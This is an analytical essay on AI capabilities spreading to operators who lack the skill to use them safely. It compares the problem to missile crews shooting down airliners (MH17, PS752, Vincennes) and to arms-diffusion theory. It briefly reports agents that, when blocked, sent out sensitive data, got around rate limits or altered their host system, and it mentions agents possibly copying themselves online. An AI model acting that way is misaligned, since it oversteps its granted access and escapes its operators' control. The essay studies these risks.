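# Controlling the spread of powerful AI to operators who lack the competence to use it safely

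## Who counts as an operator without the competence to use a powerful system safely?

Companies, public agencies and private individuals can now obtain AI models that write software, run computer systems and act on their owners' behalf. Many of them can get results from a model without being able to foresee how it might fail, notice when it has failed or limit the damage. Governments and manufacturers that supply advanced weapons have faced a similar problem for decades, and have responded with export licences, checks after delivery, operator training and built-in locks.

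### Basic terms

An operator is the person or organisation that puts a system to use and decides what it may do. If a bank sets up an AI system to answer its customers, the bank is the operator and the customers are users. Writers on AI often say "deployer" instead. The European Union's AI Act, whose definitions appear in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. A hobbyist who runs an AI system at home is therefore an operator in the sense used here, but not a deployer under the Act. The Act uses "operator" differently, to cover the whole supply chain, including importers and distributors.

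A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model can lose that status without changing. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions such as running commands or sending messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes agents as systems that plan, adapt over several steps and act on their surroundings with little or no human oversight.

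Operators get access to models in two main ways. They can use a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can log, restrict or end their use. Or they can use an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone can copy, run and alter an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

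### Malice, bad luck and incompetence

An accident counts as one by an unskilled operator if a competent operator would have avoided it with the same system. In a hypothetical small firm, an agent works on the customer records. If the owner tells the agent to collect card numbers for sale, the harm comes from malice. If an engineer has the agent work on a copy, denies it the right to delete anything and keeps a backup, but a previously unknown fault still corrupts some invoices, that is an accident by a skilled operator. If the owner gives the agent full control of the only copy and asks it to remove duplicates, and it deletes half the customer records, that is an accident by an unskilled operator. The owner meant no harm, but a competent person using the same agent would probably have lost nothing.

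Much of the debate about AI risk leaves out people who cause harm through incompetence. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, a definition that "excludes accidents and incompetent use of AI". This suits the paper's purpose, which is to work out when society should restrict a capability to stop people who want to do harm. Some of the restrictions it discusses, such as identity checks and access only through an interface that the supplier controls, would also affect incompetent customers. But to screen for incompetence, the supplier would have to check for different things, such as whether a customer keeps backups, which a list of known scammers wouldn't show.

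Work on accidents mostly concerns the AI system and its developer. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish four areas of risk: misuse; misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent; mistakes, in which the system causes harm without knowing that it will; and structural risks, in which harm arises between many parties with no single one at fault. They leave mistakes out of scope on the grounds that standard safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce them and has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. The remedies they name include staged deployment, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, and shields that verify an action's safety. But somebody has to apply these remedies, and when a novice decides how to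 deploy the system, there may be nobody who knows they exist.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. The loss of the customer records doesn't fit that definition well, because much of the fault lay in what the owner had allowed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides causes into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects, and also lacks a category that fits this case well.

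Some publications do cover people who misuse AI without bad intent. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) asks development teams to plan for accidental misuse by intended users as well as malicious misuse. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, classes unknowing misuse by users as an unintentional harm. The text of the EU's AI Act on Eduverse defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, which doesn't require bad intent. The closest match to an operator who lacks competence is in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), whose category of "operator-side failures" covers well-meaning operators who specify an agent's task wrongly, configure the agent wrongly or give it too wide a scope.

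Some researchers object to the division between accident and misuse. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019), in GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI*, pointed out that it leaves no room for risks such as AI's possible effect on the stability of nuclear deterrence. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected that "accident" makes a harm sound unpredictable when the people responsible should have seen it coming. Several readers replied that people are often blamed for accidents, and one cited the official commission on the Three Mile Island accident, which assigned a good deal of blame. Another, Seb Farquhar, took Krueger to be describing events that are negligent but unintended, and placed them between accident and misuse. Many accidents by unskilled operators would belong in that middle category, but not all, because some novices have had no way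 to learn what they are missing. Engineers generally use "accident" for any unplanned loss, whether or not someone is to blame, and that sense is more useful when the aim is to prevent the next one.

### Two kinds of skill

Getting a system to work requires the skill to choose a model, write instructions and connect the model to the right tools. Using it safely requires a different skill, the ability to foresee, notice and contain its failures. People learn the two at different speeds because success at a task is visible immediately, while a missing safeguard becomes apparent only when someone needs it. An operator can run an agent for months without realizing that its permissions are far too broad.

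The difference is clearer with agents. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) reports on agents that met everyday obstacles, such as a missing file or an inaccessible website, with no attacker involved. To finish the job, agents sent out sensitive data, got around limits on how often they could call a service, or changed the system they were running on. An operator who looks only at the finished task might count such a run as a success. An operator with safety skill would check beforehand what the agent could reach if it got stuck, block most of that access, and read the logs afterwards. Automation bias, which Bengio and colleagues define as the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, makes it hard to keep reading the logs.

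A careful individual can also work in a careless organisation. Organisational competence means having procedures that staff follow under pressure, backups that someone has tried to restore, and people with the authority to stop a system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses disasters outside AI to show how these safeguards decay. Chernobyl and the loss of the submarine USS Scorpion illustrate permanent rush, in which people give up safety margins for speed, and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank illustrates the suppression of bad news. A system can also fail when every component works correctly, so a filter on a model's outputs or a good benchmark score is a poor substitute for managing the whole system.

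The same paper warns against simply blaming whoever was operating the system. It borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails, and gives the pilots of Air France flight 447 as an example. The warning also applies to calling operators incompetent, because a supplier that ships an agent with every permission switched on contributes to any resulting accident, however little the buyer knew.

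The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets out ten principles for managing agents. Several of them suggest tests of an operator's competence, such as whether each agent has only the access its task requires (least privilege), whether staff can reconstruct what it did (auditability), and whether someone can halt it mid-task (interruptibility). The evidence behind the principles is uneven, and the report describes systems of many interacting agents as an area of ongoing research. Competence therefore depends on the system and how it is used. A firm that runs a customer chatbot responsibly may not be able to manage fifty agents that can move money.

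### How capability reaches new operators

Hosted access is the easiest route, since the operator needs little more than an account, and it leaves the supplier with the most control. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the developer can keep safeguards in place against both misuse and accidents. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control permanently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

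Theft is a third route. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) observe that thieves could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without assembling a talented research workforce. Thieves may be the operators with the least safety skill, because they get the model without the chance to learn how it fails by training and testing it. Clymer and colleagues also raise the more speculative possibility that AI agents might copy their own software onto the internet.

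The remaining route is replication: others train a model of the same ability for themselves, at a falling price. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a short formula. An investment of *i* dollars buys an amount of computation that depends on hardware prices, *f*<sub>h</sub>. That computation yields a level of performance *p* that depends on the efficiency of the training algorithms, *f*<sub>a</sub>:

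*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

Improvements in hardware and algorithms over time have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given sum buys better performance, which benefits the biggest spenders too. In the paper's illustration, large investors attain a new capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually individuals. By the time individuals attain it, the large investors have moved well ahead.

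The illustration assumes constant spending, equal access to improvements, and actors who use only the models they train. In practice, the largest investors have raised their spending much faster than others, which widens their lead. Hosted access, published weights and theft violate the last assumption, since each gives a capability to people who could never have paid to create it. Replication is slower than these three routes, but it would continue even if every developer blocked them all.

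The access effect thus increases the number of possible operators, while the performance effect gives each of them a stronger system. Neither effect teaches them to use it safely. Pilz and colleagues expect wider availability of dangerous capabilities to make coordination harder and so raise the chance of accidents and misuse. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that spread can also strengthen defences, distribute the benefits of AI and reduce the concentration of power. Excluding operators can therefore sacrifice some of these benefits, even when some of those operators are incompetent.

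### A simple model of accidents

A rough calculation helps to compare the measures available:

expected accidents per year = number of operators × failure rate per operator

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 skilled operators each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident in a year, and 100,000 novices each have a 1 in 100 chance.

| Group and measure | Operators | Yearly failure rate | Expected accidents |
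|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled operators | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Novices, no measures | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| Novices, 90% kept out | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Novices, safer design | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Novices, both measures | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

The novices outnumber the skilled operators a hundred to one and fail ten times as often, so they have a thousand times as many accidents. Keeping out 90% of the novices would prevent as many accidents as a design that cuts their failure rate tenfold. Export licences and customer vetting mainly reduce the number of operators, while training and built-in locks mainly reduce the failure rate. Because the two factors multiply, moderate reductions in both can prevent more accidents than a large reduction in one.

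The factors also affect each other. A good screening process turns away the most careless applicants first, which lowers the failure rate among those who remain. One that is easy to dodge may stop only the people who respect rules. A safer design may attract more novices or make existing ones less careful.

The model is more seriously misleading where a single accident could be catastrophic, because it gives every accident equal weight. Suppose one accident in 1,000 is a catastrophe. The novices would then cause an average of one catastrophe a year with no measures and one a century with both, which is still roughly a 10% chance in any given decade. That hundredfold reduction would nearly solve the problem of lost customer records, but a 10% chance per decade is far too high for a disaster from which a society could not recover.

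Nobody can learn the rate of catastrophes from past experience in time to act on it. Shah and colleagues make the general point that severe risks need a different approach from most others, because nobody can wait to see them happen before deciding what to do. Even a record with no catastrophes is weak evidence that the rate is low. If 1,000 operators run a system for a year without a catastrophe, the true annual rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Among 100,000 similar operators, that would mean about 300 catastrophes a year.

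Averages also hide how failures cluster. Thousands of operators may run the same model, and a single defect in it can affect all of them in the same week. The worst accident could also come from a skilled operator. If Pilz and colleagues are right that dangerous capabilities usually appear first among the largest investors, the first people able to cause a catastrophe by accident will be among the most skilled, and restrictions on novices would not stop them.

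## What happened when missile crews could fire but misidentified the target?

Air-defence forces have several times shot down aircraft by mistake because crews who could work the weapons misidentified the target. These cases are therefore useful for studying the skill of using a weapon safely separately from the skill of getting a result with it. The operator in each case is the armed force that used the weapon, so the missing competence could be the crew's or its commanders', or the equipment could be unfit for the job.

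### How a crew identifies an aircraft

Radar shows an aircraft's position, height, speed and heading, but not whose aircraft it is, so armed forces use a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The crew's equipment sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because airliners do not carry the military codes and a friendly aircraft's transponder may be faulty, switched off or set to the wrong code.

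An aircraft's failure to answer an identification signal is weaker evidence that it is hostile when more of the traffic is civilian. Suppose, with invented figures, that 150 airliners and 5 enemy aircraft come within range of a launcher in a day, and none of them answers. About 97% of the silent aircraft are then airliners, so a crew that treated silence as proof of hostility would nearly always be wrong. Height, speed and heading help to identify an aircraft, but an airliner and a military transport can be similar in all three. Flight plans, air traffic control and other radars would help more, but a crew can get that information only from outside its own launcher.

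### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile hit Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Separatists of the self-declared Donetsk People's Republic (DPR) were fighting the Ukrainian army there with Russian support. A Buk, a Soviet-designed air-defence system carried on tracked vehicles, had fired the missile from a field near Pervomaiskyi. The Hague District Court began trying four men in their absence in March 2020. In November 2022 it sentenced three of them to life imprisonment and acquitted the fourth, as it announced in *Life imprisonment for causing Flight MH17 to crash*.

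A Buk launcher normally works as part of a group. A Joint Investigation Team of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Malaysia, Belgium and Ukraine traced this launcher to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. Each of the brigade's battalions had 11 Buk vehicles, according to the team's *Transcript of press conference JIT MH17 on 8 February 2023* (2023): a command vehicle, a radar vehicle, six launchers with their own radar and three without. A launcher with its own radar usually has a crew of four, and only its commander may fire. One such launcher went to the field near Pervomaiskyi without the radar or command vehicle.

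The launcher could still find, track and hit an aircraft on its own. MacDonald (2015), an editor at the *Kyiv Post*, puts its range at about 32 kilometres and its maximum target height at about 22 kilometres, more than twice as high as airliners fly. MacDonald also cites the aviation expert Michael Pietrucha, who explains that the Buk's targeting system does not use transponder signals for identification because military and civil aircraft often use the same transponder modes. According to Pietrucha, the crew would need a connection to a national air traffic control system to tell an airliner from a military threat. He thinks that without one, even a fully trained crew could shoot down an airliner by mistake.

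If that is right, the other ten vehicles would not have been enough to prevent the error. A search radar covers more of the sky, and a command vehicle connects launchers to headquarters, but headquarters can identify an airliner only if somebody there has the civil flight data. As far as anyone has shown, no system for getting that information to the lone crew existed that day.

The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view of the equipment when it held Russia responsible in July 2025. It accepted Dutch evidence that a launcher acting alone "could not distinguish" military from civil aircraft, FlightGlobal reported. It concluded that using one in isolation breaks the law of war unless the force takes other steps to identify its targets, and that Russia had taken none. Nor had Russia told Ukraine the launcher was there or closed the airspace around it. *Analysis of the ECtHR Judgment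 in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), by the Ukrainian legal group ULAG, adds that the court expected checking whether the aircraft was military to be part of planning the attack, which makes commanders as well as the crew responsible for it.

In the Hague District Court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the Dutch judges say that the launcher requires "a highly trained crew" and that firing follows a set procedure in several stages, so nobody launches a missile by accident or on impulse. They also found that the launcher had come from Russia with its own crew, whereas a popular account of the disaster has untrained rebels getting hold of a weapon they did not understand. The Joint Investigation Team's *MH17 Rapport* (2023) quotes the relevant part of the judgment. Igor Girkin, the DPR's defence minister, had asked in June 2014 for longer-range air defences with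 trained crews, because the DPR had no time to train anyone.

But the judges did not establish who the crew members were, how they acted in the minutes before the launch or who gave the order. When the judges referred to a highly trained crew, they were describing what the weapon requires, not making a finding about these people's training or experience. The investigators later found 35 officers of the brigade who may have been near the border at the time and whose rank and position suggested they could operate such a launcher. Three officers' names came up as possible participants, but the team could not confirm that any of them took part and suspended the investigation. The European Court left open whether a Russian soldier or a separatist fired the missile.

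The limited evidence about the launch site fits a crew of specialists who made a mistake. One witness described four soldiers who looked different from the fighters at the checkpoint and wore helmets with "ears", which the Public Prosecution Service (2021) matched to the headsets that crews wear inside the launcher. Another witness, a volunteer fighter, testified that the men celebrated because everyone, including the commanders, said that a military transport had come down. A local commander came back from the wreckage and told him there were children's toys there. The judges thought it completely implausible that anyone had shot down an airliner on purpose, but they considered a mistake plausible, especially with a single launcher and no other aircraft nearby to compare with the target.

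Nobody knows what prompted the launch. The Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation into the main scenario* (2020) examines an intercepted call in which a spotter reported one aircraft, too high to see behind the clouds. The call ended 47 seconds before the estimated time of launch. According to a Ukrainian training manual, a crew needs at least two and a half minutes to bring a launcher from standby to readiness, so the call could have influenced the launch only if the launcher was already prepared. The prosecutors found no evidence that the message reached the crew, and were unsure whether the aircraft was MH17.

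The crew's own radar offered one clue, the aircraft's altitude. Ukraine had closed the airspace to civil flights below 32,000 feet because it believed the separatists had nothing that could reach higher, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Ioppa and Others v. Ukraine* (2026) sets out. MH17 was flying at 33,000 feet. The two Ukrainian military aircraft attacked earlier that week had been at about 21,300 and 27,000 feet. Anyone who knew these figures had some reason to suspect that an aircraft at 33,000 feet was civil, though a military transport could have flown there too. Nobody has established whether the crew knew them.

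The DPR lacked the skill to operate a Buk, and Girkin knew it. Russia sent a crew that could, but without any reliable means of identifying its targets. The clearest failures were therefore in the equipment and in the command that chose to use it under a busy civil air route. The crew may also have been careless, but the evidence does not show it.

### Flight PS752

Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 left Tehran at 06:12 on 8 January 2020. Minutes later, a missile unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked US positions in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, so its air defences were on their highest alert.

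According to Iran, the crew misidentified the aircraft because the launcher's radar was 105 degrees out of alignment after the unit moved about 100 metres at 04:54. Such a misalignment adds the same angle to every target's bearing, so an aircraft to the south-east, at 125 degrees, would appear to the south-west, at 230 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport would seem to be coming from the direction of Iraq. Iran said that communications with headquarters then failed and that the operator fired without the required approval.

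If this is true, the crew made at least two mistakes that competent people should avoid: it did not check the launcher's alignment after moving it, and it fired without approval. Both are failures of safety skill, since the launcher worked well enough to hit what it was aimed at.

The Canadian government, which had lost many citizens and residents on the flight, set up a team to test Iran's account. The Forensic Team's *COMMAND AND CONTROL FAILURES* relies on the fact that people outside the crew can easily detect a constant error. Four other airliners took off from the same airport between 04:54 and 06:12, on similar paths. Each would have appeared in the wrong part of the sky on the crew's display, while headquarters should have had its true position. Comparing the two positions for a single flight would have exposed the fault. The team concluded that the crew's superiors "very likely missed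 numerous opportunities" to prevent the disaster, and that any of the four earlier flights could have met the same fate.

The strength of this conclusion depends on when the launcher was operating. Iran claimed that the unit was on standby until 06:07, five minutes before PS752 took off. Missile experts told the Canadian team that if standby meant switching the radar off, the misalignment would have been harder to notice. The team thought the unit had more likely been operating since it finished moving, because few commanders would leave a launcher idle when they expected an attack. That inference is reasonable, but the team had no access to the unit's records or crew. Headquarters had several chances to catch the error if the radar was on for 78 minutes before take-off, but far fewer if it was on for only five.

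The communications failure also raises questions about the commanders. The Canadians found no evidence of jamming and thought an overloaded system was the more likely cause. A general outage should have affected other missile units too, but Iran had not reported that it did. Iran also had not explained why its planners had given crews no backup line to headquarters on a night when they knew airliners would be flying.

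More senior officials had made the crew's job harder. According to the Government of Canada's *CONCLUSION*, these officials judged the risk of misidentifying an airliner to be "low", kept the airspace over Tehran open and relied on a single safeguard, military clearance of departing flights. Iran had a civil-military centre with radar data and flight information for PS752, but has not shown that any of this reached the launcher. Iran's final report considered possible military failures only at the level of the man who fired. The Canadians found no evidence of premeditation and accepted that he had probably misidentified the aircraft, but they also held officials much higher in the chain of command responsible.

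The crew that shot down MH17 apparently had no supporting system for identifying civil aircraft. The Iranian crew had one, at least formally, but it failed during the kind of alert for which it was needed.

### The Russian Il-20 over Syria

Crews can also misidentify an ally's aircraft. On 17 September 2018 a Syrian crew fired at Israeli jets that had been attacking targets near Latakia, on the Syrian coast. The missile instead hit a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance aircraft, killing all 15 people on board. The crew used an S-200, a long-range system from the 1960s that Syria had obtained from the Soviet Union.

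Russia's defence ministry accused the Israeli pilots of using the larger Il-20 as cover and said Israel had given it only about a minute's warning of the attack. The Israeli military replied that its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when the Syrians fired, and that the Syrian crews had not bothered to check whether Russian aircraft were nearby. Israel's account implies that the Syrians were reckless, but if Russia's is right, a better crew might have made the same mistake. Both governments had an interest in who was blamed, so neither account can settle how competent the crew was.

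A week later, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that Syria would receive the more modern S-300 system, and that Russia would fit Syrian command posts with automated control systems previously reserved for its own forces. Shoigu said these would allow the Syrians to identify all Russian aircraft. If so, the Syrians had lacked a reliable way to do this, even though Russian aircraft had been flying from a base near Latakia for three years. Russia agreed to provide the better identification equipment only after the lack of it had led to the deaths of its own airmen.

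### Three American F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters came down in Kuwait within a short time on the morning of 2 March 2026, during the US campaign against Iran. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, said in a brief statement that the jets were "mistakenly shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and CENTCOM announced an investigation.

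The statement did not specify the weapon, as Air Data News noted, though "air defenses" suggests missiles launched from the ground. The *Wall Street Journal* soon reported, citing three people familiar with initial reports, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. The military news site TWZ could not confirm that report in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026), but found it plausible because video of one falling jet showed damage to the tail and all six crew members had survived, which would be less likely after hits by large ground-launched missiles. New Lines Magazine wrote that most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot, an American-made ground-based system.

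These versions imply different errors. A Patriot crew would have relied on radar and IFF, much like the crews in the earlier cases. A fighter pilot close enough to see the F-15Es would have had better evidence than any of them. TWZ later wrote that the engagement took place within visual range, called that bizarre, and repeated another pilot's speculation that the Kuwaiti pilot might have fired on purpose. That speculation is a poor basis for any conclusion about competence.

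No published finding had explained the shootdown by early December 2026. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported on Congressional Research Service data that lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses, which confirms the kind of event but not its cause. Kuwait had American equipment and training, and its forces presumably had some means of following their ally's jets. They may still have been able to fire advanced weapons but not identify targets, but the fault might equally have been an American one, such as a wrong IFF code or an unannounced flight.

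### The USS Vincennes

Well-equipped crews from a leading military power have also misidentified targets, so poor training and missing equipment do not explain all such errors. The best-known example is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced system for tracking and engaging aircraft. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, the ship shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board.

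The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the ship's computer recordings. The recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civil transponder code. Crew members in the control room called out that it was descending towards the ship, and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. One of them had seen a military transponder code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and Iranian fighters. The crew sent repeated radio warnings and got no reply. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner had taken off.

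Fogarty concluded that the Aegis system had worked as designed. He thought stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. The crew had received warnings of possible Iranian attacks and were already in a battle, so an aircraft heading towards the ship fitted what they expected. They also had to compare successive readings of an aircraft's height to tell whether it was climbing or descending, because the large screens in the control room did not show the trend. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

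The crew of the Vincennes mainly lacked the ability to handle information under pressure as a team. The ship had the airliner's correct height and transponder code, but the crew acted on incorrect ones. In the case of MH17, the crew near Pervomaiskyi may have had no way to find out that its target was an airliner. Better equipment can supply the information that a lone launcher lacks, but people still have to notice and believe it.

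Later US incidents suggest that the Vincennes was not a unique lapse. In December 2024 the US Navy shot down one of its own F/A-18s over the Red Sea while trying to intercept missiles. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) mentions that case in reporting the loss of a US F-16 on 4 December 2026. The pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military's preliminary assessment called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Investigators had not yet explained the second incident, and it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16.

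### What a list of disasters can establish

The Vincennes case shows that even a trained crew with excellent equipment can misidentify its target. If Iran's account of the misalignment is correct, PS752 shows that a crew can hit a target without knowing where its equipment is pointing. Both cases also suggest that the competence to use a weapon safely depends on the organisation as well as the people at the controls. In each case, someone outside the crew had information that could have stopped the launch, but it did not reach the person who decided to fire.

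It is much harder to say how often poor training is to blame. None of the inquiries found an untrained crew, which might suggest that training makes little difference. But trained crews do most of the operating, so they will cause most of the disasters even if they are much safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that trained crews operate launchers for 1,000 days for every 10 days that untrained crews do, and that an untrained crew is ten times as likely to shoot down the wrong aircraft on any given day. Trained crews would still cause ten out of every eleven such disasters:

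1,000 × 1 ÷ (1,000 × 1 + 10 × 10) = 10/11

A list of five disasters would then contain no untrained crew about 62% of the time, since (10/11)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.62. A short list with no untrained crews is therefore compatible with a tenfold difference in risk. To measure the difference, a researcher would need to know how many crews of each kind were on duty, how often they met an aircraft they could not identify, and how often they correctly held their fire. Armed forces seldom publish such figures, and there is usually no public record when a crew holds its fire.

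Selection also makes some shared features look more important than they are. All of these shootdowns happened during fighting or when an attack seemed imminent, which fits the idea that people see the enemy they expect. But missile crews rarely fire in other circumstances, so successful interceptions would share the same feature. The Vincennes inquiry is better evidence for the effect of expectation, because its investigators could compare the crew's reports with the recorded data and see where they differed.

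The quality of the evidence varies just as much. The inquiry into the Vincennes had the ship's recordings and could interview its crew, although the navy was investigating itself. The Dutch judges had witnesses and intercepted calls but nobody from inside the launcher, and Russia denied that the launcher had ever been in Ukraine. The evidence on the Il-20 is mainly statements from governments that disagree with each other, and the evidence on Kuwait is a short announcement and anonymous sources. Counting how many of the five disasters were "due to incompetence" would give these cases equal weight, and the total would depend largely on whose accounts the person counting believed.

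The cases are more useful for deciding what a test of competence should cover. A supplier who tested only whether a crew could find, track and hit a target would probably have passed the crews of the Vincennes and of the Iranian launcher, and a programme for training foreign forces could easily teach only those skills. The Iranian unit also needed a routine for checking its alignment after a move, a second line to headquarters and a firm rule to hold fire when both lines were dead. That last rule, like any coded lock that would enforce it, carries a risk, because if the aircraft had been American, a crew that waited for approval might have been its first target.

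## Does difficulty keep unskilled operators away?

The separatists in eastern Ukraine could not operate a Buk launcher in 2014, so they had to ask Russia for crews as well as weapons. The launcher's difficulty kept untrained people from using it, but it did not help a trained crew recognise an airliner. Researchers in international security have studied for decades how difficulty limits who can use a weapon, mostly to explain why some states acquire new weapons long before others. If AI models were as hard to use as missile launchers, many of the least competent operators would never get one working.

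### Money, organisation and tacit knowledge

The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory, a leading account, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary, to adopt a military innovation a state needs enough money to buy or build the technology, and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains or operates. Horowitz calls the cost of an innovation its financial intensity, and the ability to make such changes organisational capital. An armed force has more organisational capital if it spends money on experiments, defines its purpose broadly and has had less time to become set in its habits.

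The two requirements, money and organisational change, exclude different actors. Aircraft carriers demand a great deal of both, because a navy has to pay for the ship and learn to run an airfield at sea. Suicide bombing costs little, but a group has to change how it recruits and how it justifies itself, and some long-established groups, such as the Provisional IRA, never adopted it. Horowitz concludes that expensive innovations favour rich states, while innovations that disrupt existing organisations can favour smaller and nimbler actors.

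Organisational capital is hard to measure, however. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, critics object that Horowitz measures a terrorist group's flexibility by its age, when they think size would be a better measure. Until researchers agree on a measure, the theory is better at explaining who adopted an innovation than at predicting who will.

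Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying another state's weapons has become much harder because weapons have become much more complex. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, but China has struggled to build jet fighters that rival those of the United States. Part of the obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors remarked that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", as quoted in a War on the Rocks article on the same research.

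Gilli and Gilli describe the difficulty of copying a fighter rather than flying one, and a state that buys the finished aircraft avoids most of that difficulty. Horowitz's theory is closer to the problem of unskilled operators, but it concerns who can use a weapon effectively and bears on safety only indirectly. An armed force that has to set up training courses, maintenance crews and a chain of command before its weapon works will probably acquire some safety skill along the way. These don't guarantee safe use, however, since the crew of the USS Vincennes had all of them and still shot down an airliner.

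### Would new nuclear states be careful?

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995), the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan argued over whether states that managed to acquire nuclear weapons would also handle them safely. Waltz had made the optimistic case in a 1981 paper subtitled *More May Be Better*.

Waltz argued that the consequences of a nuclear war are so obvious that fear of them makes even a reckless or mediocre leader cautious, and that a state needs only a few weapons to deter an attack. He added that a small arsenal is easier to guard and that a poor state will look after the few weapons it has. As evidence, he pointed out that no two nuclear states had fought a major war, that new nuclear states had behaved much like the old ones, and that China had kept control of its weapons during the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution.

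Sagan replied that organisations control the weapons and don't reliably do what a frightened leader would want. Military units follow fixed routines, protect their own interests and hide their mistakes. He also drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Small faults will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw when a system has complicated interactions between its parts and little slack between steps. Sagan expected new nuclear states to do worse than the superpowers because they would have less money for safety devices, and secrecy would shield their programmes from criticism.

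Much of Sagan's evidence came from American records. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. A wiring error made the alarm at a base in Wisconsin signal nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan also cited Iraq's unfinished bomb. Its design packed so much weapons-grade uranium into the core that it would always have been on the verge of going off, and a UN inspector said he wouldn't want to be nearby if it fell off a desk.

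In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, and it later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. The launch was the kind of organisational failure that Sagan predicted, while Pakistan's decision not to retaliate was the restraint that Waltz expected. Sagan's argument is more convincing on accidents, because Waltz's mechanism restrains people who are making a decision, and nobody decided to launch that missile.

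Waltz's mechanism also works only if the operator knows how much harm a failure would do. Any head of government knows what a nuclear weapon does, but a person who installs an AI assistant to sort email may not know that it could also delete all the messages. Sagan's mechanism doesn't depend on this knowledge, and he was describing operators who had already overcome enormous obstacles to get their weapons.

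### Why AI may remove the filter

People learn how most complicated machines fail while learning to get results from them. Student pilots practise recovering from a stall long before they fly alone, and they can't get a licence until they can do it. Every licensed pilot has therefore felt how an aircraft behaves in a stall.

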